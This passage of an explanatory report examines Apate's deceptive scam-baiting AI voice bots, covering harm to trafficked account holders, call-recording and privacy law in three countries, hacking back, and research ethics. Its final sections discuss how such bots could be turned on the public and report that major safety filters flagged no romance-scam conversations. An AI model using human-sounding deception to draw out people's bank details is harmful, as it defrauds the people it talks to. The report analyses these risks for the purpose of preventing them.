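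An account number that a bot collects can belong to a trafficked person. Some survivors told OHCHR that syndicates had forced them to open bank accounts or hand over existing ones, and one Thai woman faced criminal charges over hers after her rescue. Experts warned that people in this position can permanently lose access to banking. ICAT's *Forced into Crime* (2026), a statement by the UN agencies that work against trafficking, calls for protecting such people instead of punishing them. A bank should still stop payments to the account, but a bot's alert doesn't show that the account holder is a criminal.

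Apate treats scammers' anger as something to celebrate. Kaafar told McCarty Carino that the company's dashboard includes a milestone for the ten millionth "F-word" from a scammer, and he described Apate's business as the "deception of bad people". The milestone is presumably a joke, since reaching it in 2.5 million conversations would take an average of four per conversation. Swearing would also be a poor measure of success, because the first scammer to swear did so after finding out that he was talking to a chatbot. The joke is harmless if the caller is a well-paid fraudster but ugly if he is about to be punished for the wasted call, and Apate usually can't know which is true.

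### Who may record the call?

No court in Australia, Britain or the United States seems to have ruled on bots like Apate's, so whether they are lawful depends on general laws about phone calls and privacy.

Australia's Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 prohibits listening to or recording a call as it passes through the network without the knowledge of the person making it. TPG's customers could agree to the bots in their contracts, but their consent wouldn't be enough, because the caller must know about the recording and a scammer who thinks the bot is a pensioner doesn't.

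Much therefore depends on whether the call has already arrived. There is a good argument that a call to a honeypot number has, because the company that controls the number is the recipient. It is less clear that a diverted call has arrived, since the caller dialled a customer who never received it.

The Act has an exception for an operator's employees when they need to intercept calls to run the network or to trace people suspected of telecommunications crimes. This exception fits a filter that blocks calls better than a long conversation with another company's bot. In 2021, the government changed the regulations to make clear that operators could block malicious text messages, which suggests that the limits of the exception weren't obvious even for simple blocking. The Telecommunications Act 1997 also restricts what operators may disclose about the contents of calls, so TPG needs legal grounds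 to pass on what a caller said.

State laws on listening devices differ. In Victoria and Queensland, people may generally record a conversation they take part in without telling the other side. New South Wales normally requires everyone's consent, but makes an exception for a participant who reasonably needs the recording to protect their lawful interests. Fraud prevention is a strong reason to record, but the exception applies only if the company behind a bot counts as a participant.

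The Privacy Act 1988 also requires companies to collect personal information by fair means. Australia's privacy regulator says in its guidance that deception is generally unfair, but that collecting information secretly may be fair in a fraud investigation.

That justification no longer holds if the caller turns out to be honest. If a clinic rings a patient and reaches a bot, the recording may contain a name and a medical appointment. TPG has a reason to keep the clinic's number, so that its filter doesn't repeat the mistake, but it hardly needs the conversation. The Privacy Act requires companies to take reasonable steps to destroy personal information they no longer need, or to remove identifying details from it. TPG and Apate don't seem to have said how long they keep such recordings, or whether honest callers ever learn about them.

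British law gives operators somewhat clearer permission. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows a telecom provider, or somebody acting on its behalf, to intercept calls for purposes related to running the service or enforcing laws on its use. That provision helps a contractor like Apate, though a long conversation with a bot might still go beyond those purposes. People may also record their own calls. Data protection law still applies to the recording, so a company needs a lawful reason to keep it and must delete it when that reason ends.

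US federal law allows a call to be recorded if one participant consents. Phone companies may also intercept calls when necessary to protect their own rights or property, but they may not monitor customers' calls at random except to check quality. Several states are stricter. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential call, and people can sue for $5,000 per violation. An honest caller might sue, although a scammer is unlikely to.

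An announcement that the call is being recorded would remove many of these doubts. It would also tell the scammer that something was wrong.

### Honeypots and hacking back

Richard Buckland, the professor who warned about honest callers reaching bots, distinguishes a honeypot, which waits for attackers, from hacking back, which means breaking into their systems. Computer crime laws in all three countries prohibit unauthorised access, with no general exception for criminals' computers.

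Some private scam-baiters go beyond deception and hack the scammers. Jim Browning, whose calls O2 used for Daisy, got into the computers and security cameras of an Indian call centre, and the BBC broadcast some of the footage in 2020. His work exposed fraud, but a private hacker can pick the wrong target or damage evidence that the police need.

Baiting can do harm without any hacking. *Ethical Scam Baiting as an Intelligence Tool*, from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), reports that hobbyists took up baiting when authorities treated email fraud as minor and sometimes blamed the victims. Some baiters then turned it into a game, with points for what they could make a scammer do, and some of these activities drew in innocent people. Most of the larger communities adopted rules, but other groups had none. In "cash baiting", baiters try to get money out of the scammer, which can itself be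 fraud.

Apate's honeypot numbers and diverted calls are on the honeypot side of Buckland's distinction, but its bots are less passive when they join online groups to look for scammers. CHATTERBOX never contacted anyone first or tried to revive a conversation that the other side had dropped. A person approved each of its first ten replies to a new contact and ended the conversation if it didn't clearly look like a scam. The university's ethics board let the researchers deceive people without their consent, after concluding that the risk to those people was minimal.

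The CHATTERBOX researchers argued that their work shouldn't harm even the scammers, because they removed contact details from the transcripts and didn't try to identify anyone. Apate can't rely on that argument, because its customers pay for the details that let a bank freeze an account. It needs to argue instead that stopping a theft is worth the harm to the person attempting it.

Unlike anonymous baiters, banks and telecom operators answer to regulators, and their customers can complain to an ombudsman. But they also work on a much larger scale. A bad rule in TPG's filter could send thousands of honest callers to the bots before anyone noticed, whereas a careless hobbyist might deceive one.

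### Could somebody turn the bots on the public?

Apate's bots sound human, win a stranger's confidence and draw out bank details. A scammer would want an AI that does the same.

Stealing Apate's software would probably not help criminals much, though, because they can already get similar tools. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a report by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates criminal networks, describes how scam compounds use AI made for legitimate purposes. CHATTERBOX's language model cost only about $2 a day at peak use. Safety filters do little to stop them either. Gressel and colleagues tested filters from Meta, Google and OpenAI on romance scam conversations, and the filters flagged none of them. Most of the messages look like friendly chat, and the harm becomes clear only from the whole conversation.

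Apate's data may be more valuable to a thief than its bots. Transcripts of millions of conversations would be good material for training an AI scammer because they would show which scripts scammers use and how they respond when a target has doubts. A leaked list of honeypot numbers would let scammers avoid calling the bots.

A customer could also misuse the system. An operator that can divert a scammer's call can also divert a call from a journalist's source, and a bot posing as the journalist could find out what the source wanted to say. There is no sign that anyone has done this with Apate's bots. But the company's choice of customers matters, because it sells to government agencies and wants more customers abroad.

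The safeguards that Apate and its partners have described, such as the way out for honest callers that GSMA reports, would do little against a thief or a dishonest customer. Apate doesn't seem to have published rules for vetting its customers, or said whether it marks its synthetic voices so that others can recognise them. In 2023, Molloy described those voices as clones, which raises the question of whose voices they copy and whether those people agreed.

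Apate could reduce the risk considerably by making its phone bots unable to place calls. A bot that can dial could be used to call a list of pensioners. American regulators already treat placing calls differently from answering them. Since February 2024, they have applied the robocall rules to calls that use AI-generated voices, so the caller generally needs the other person's consent. Apate's phone bots are known for answering calls, but the company doesn't appear to have said whether its software prevents them from making any.
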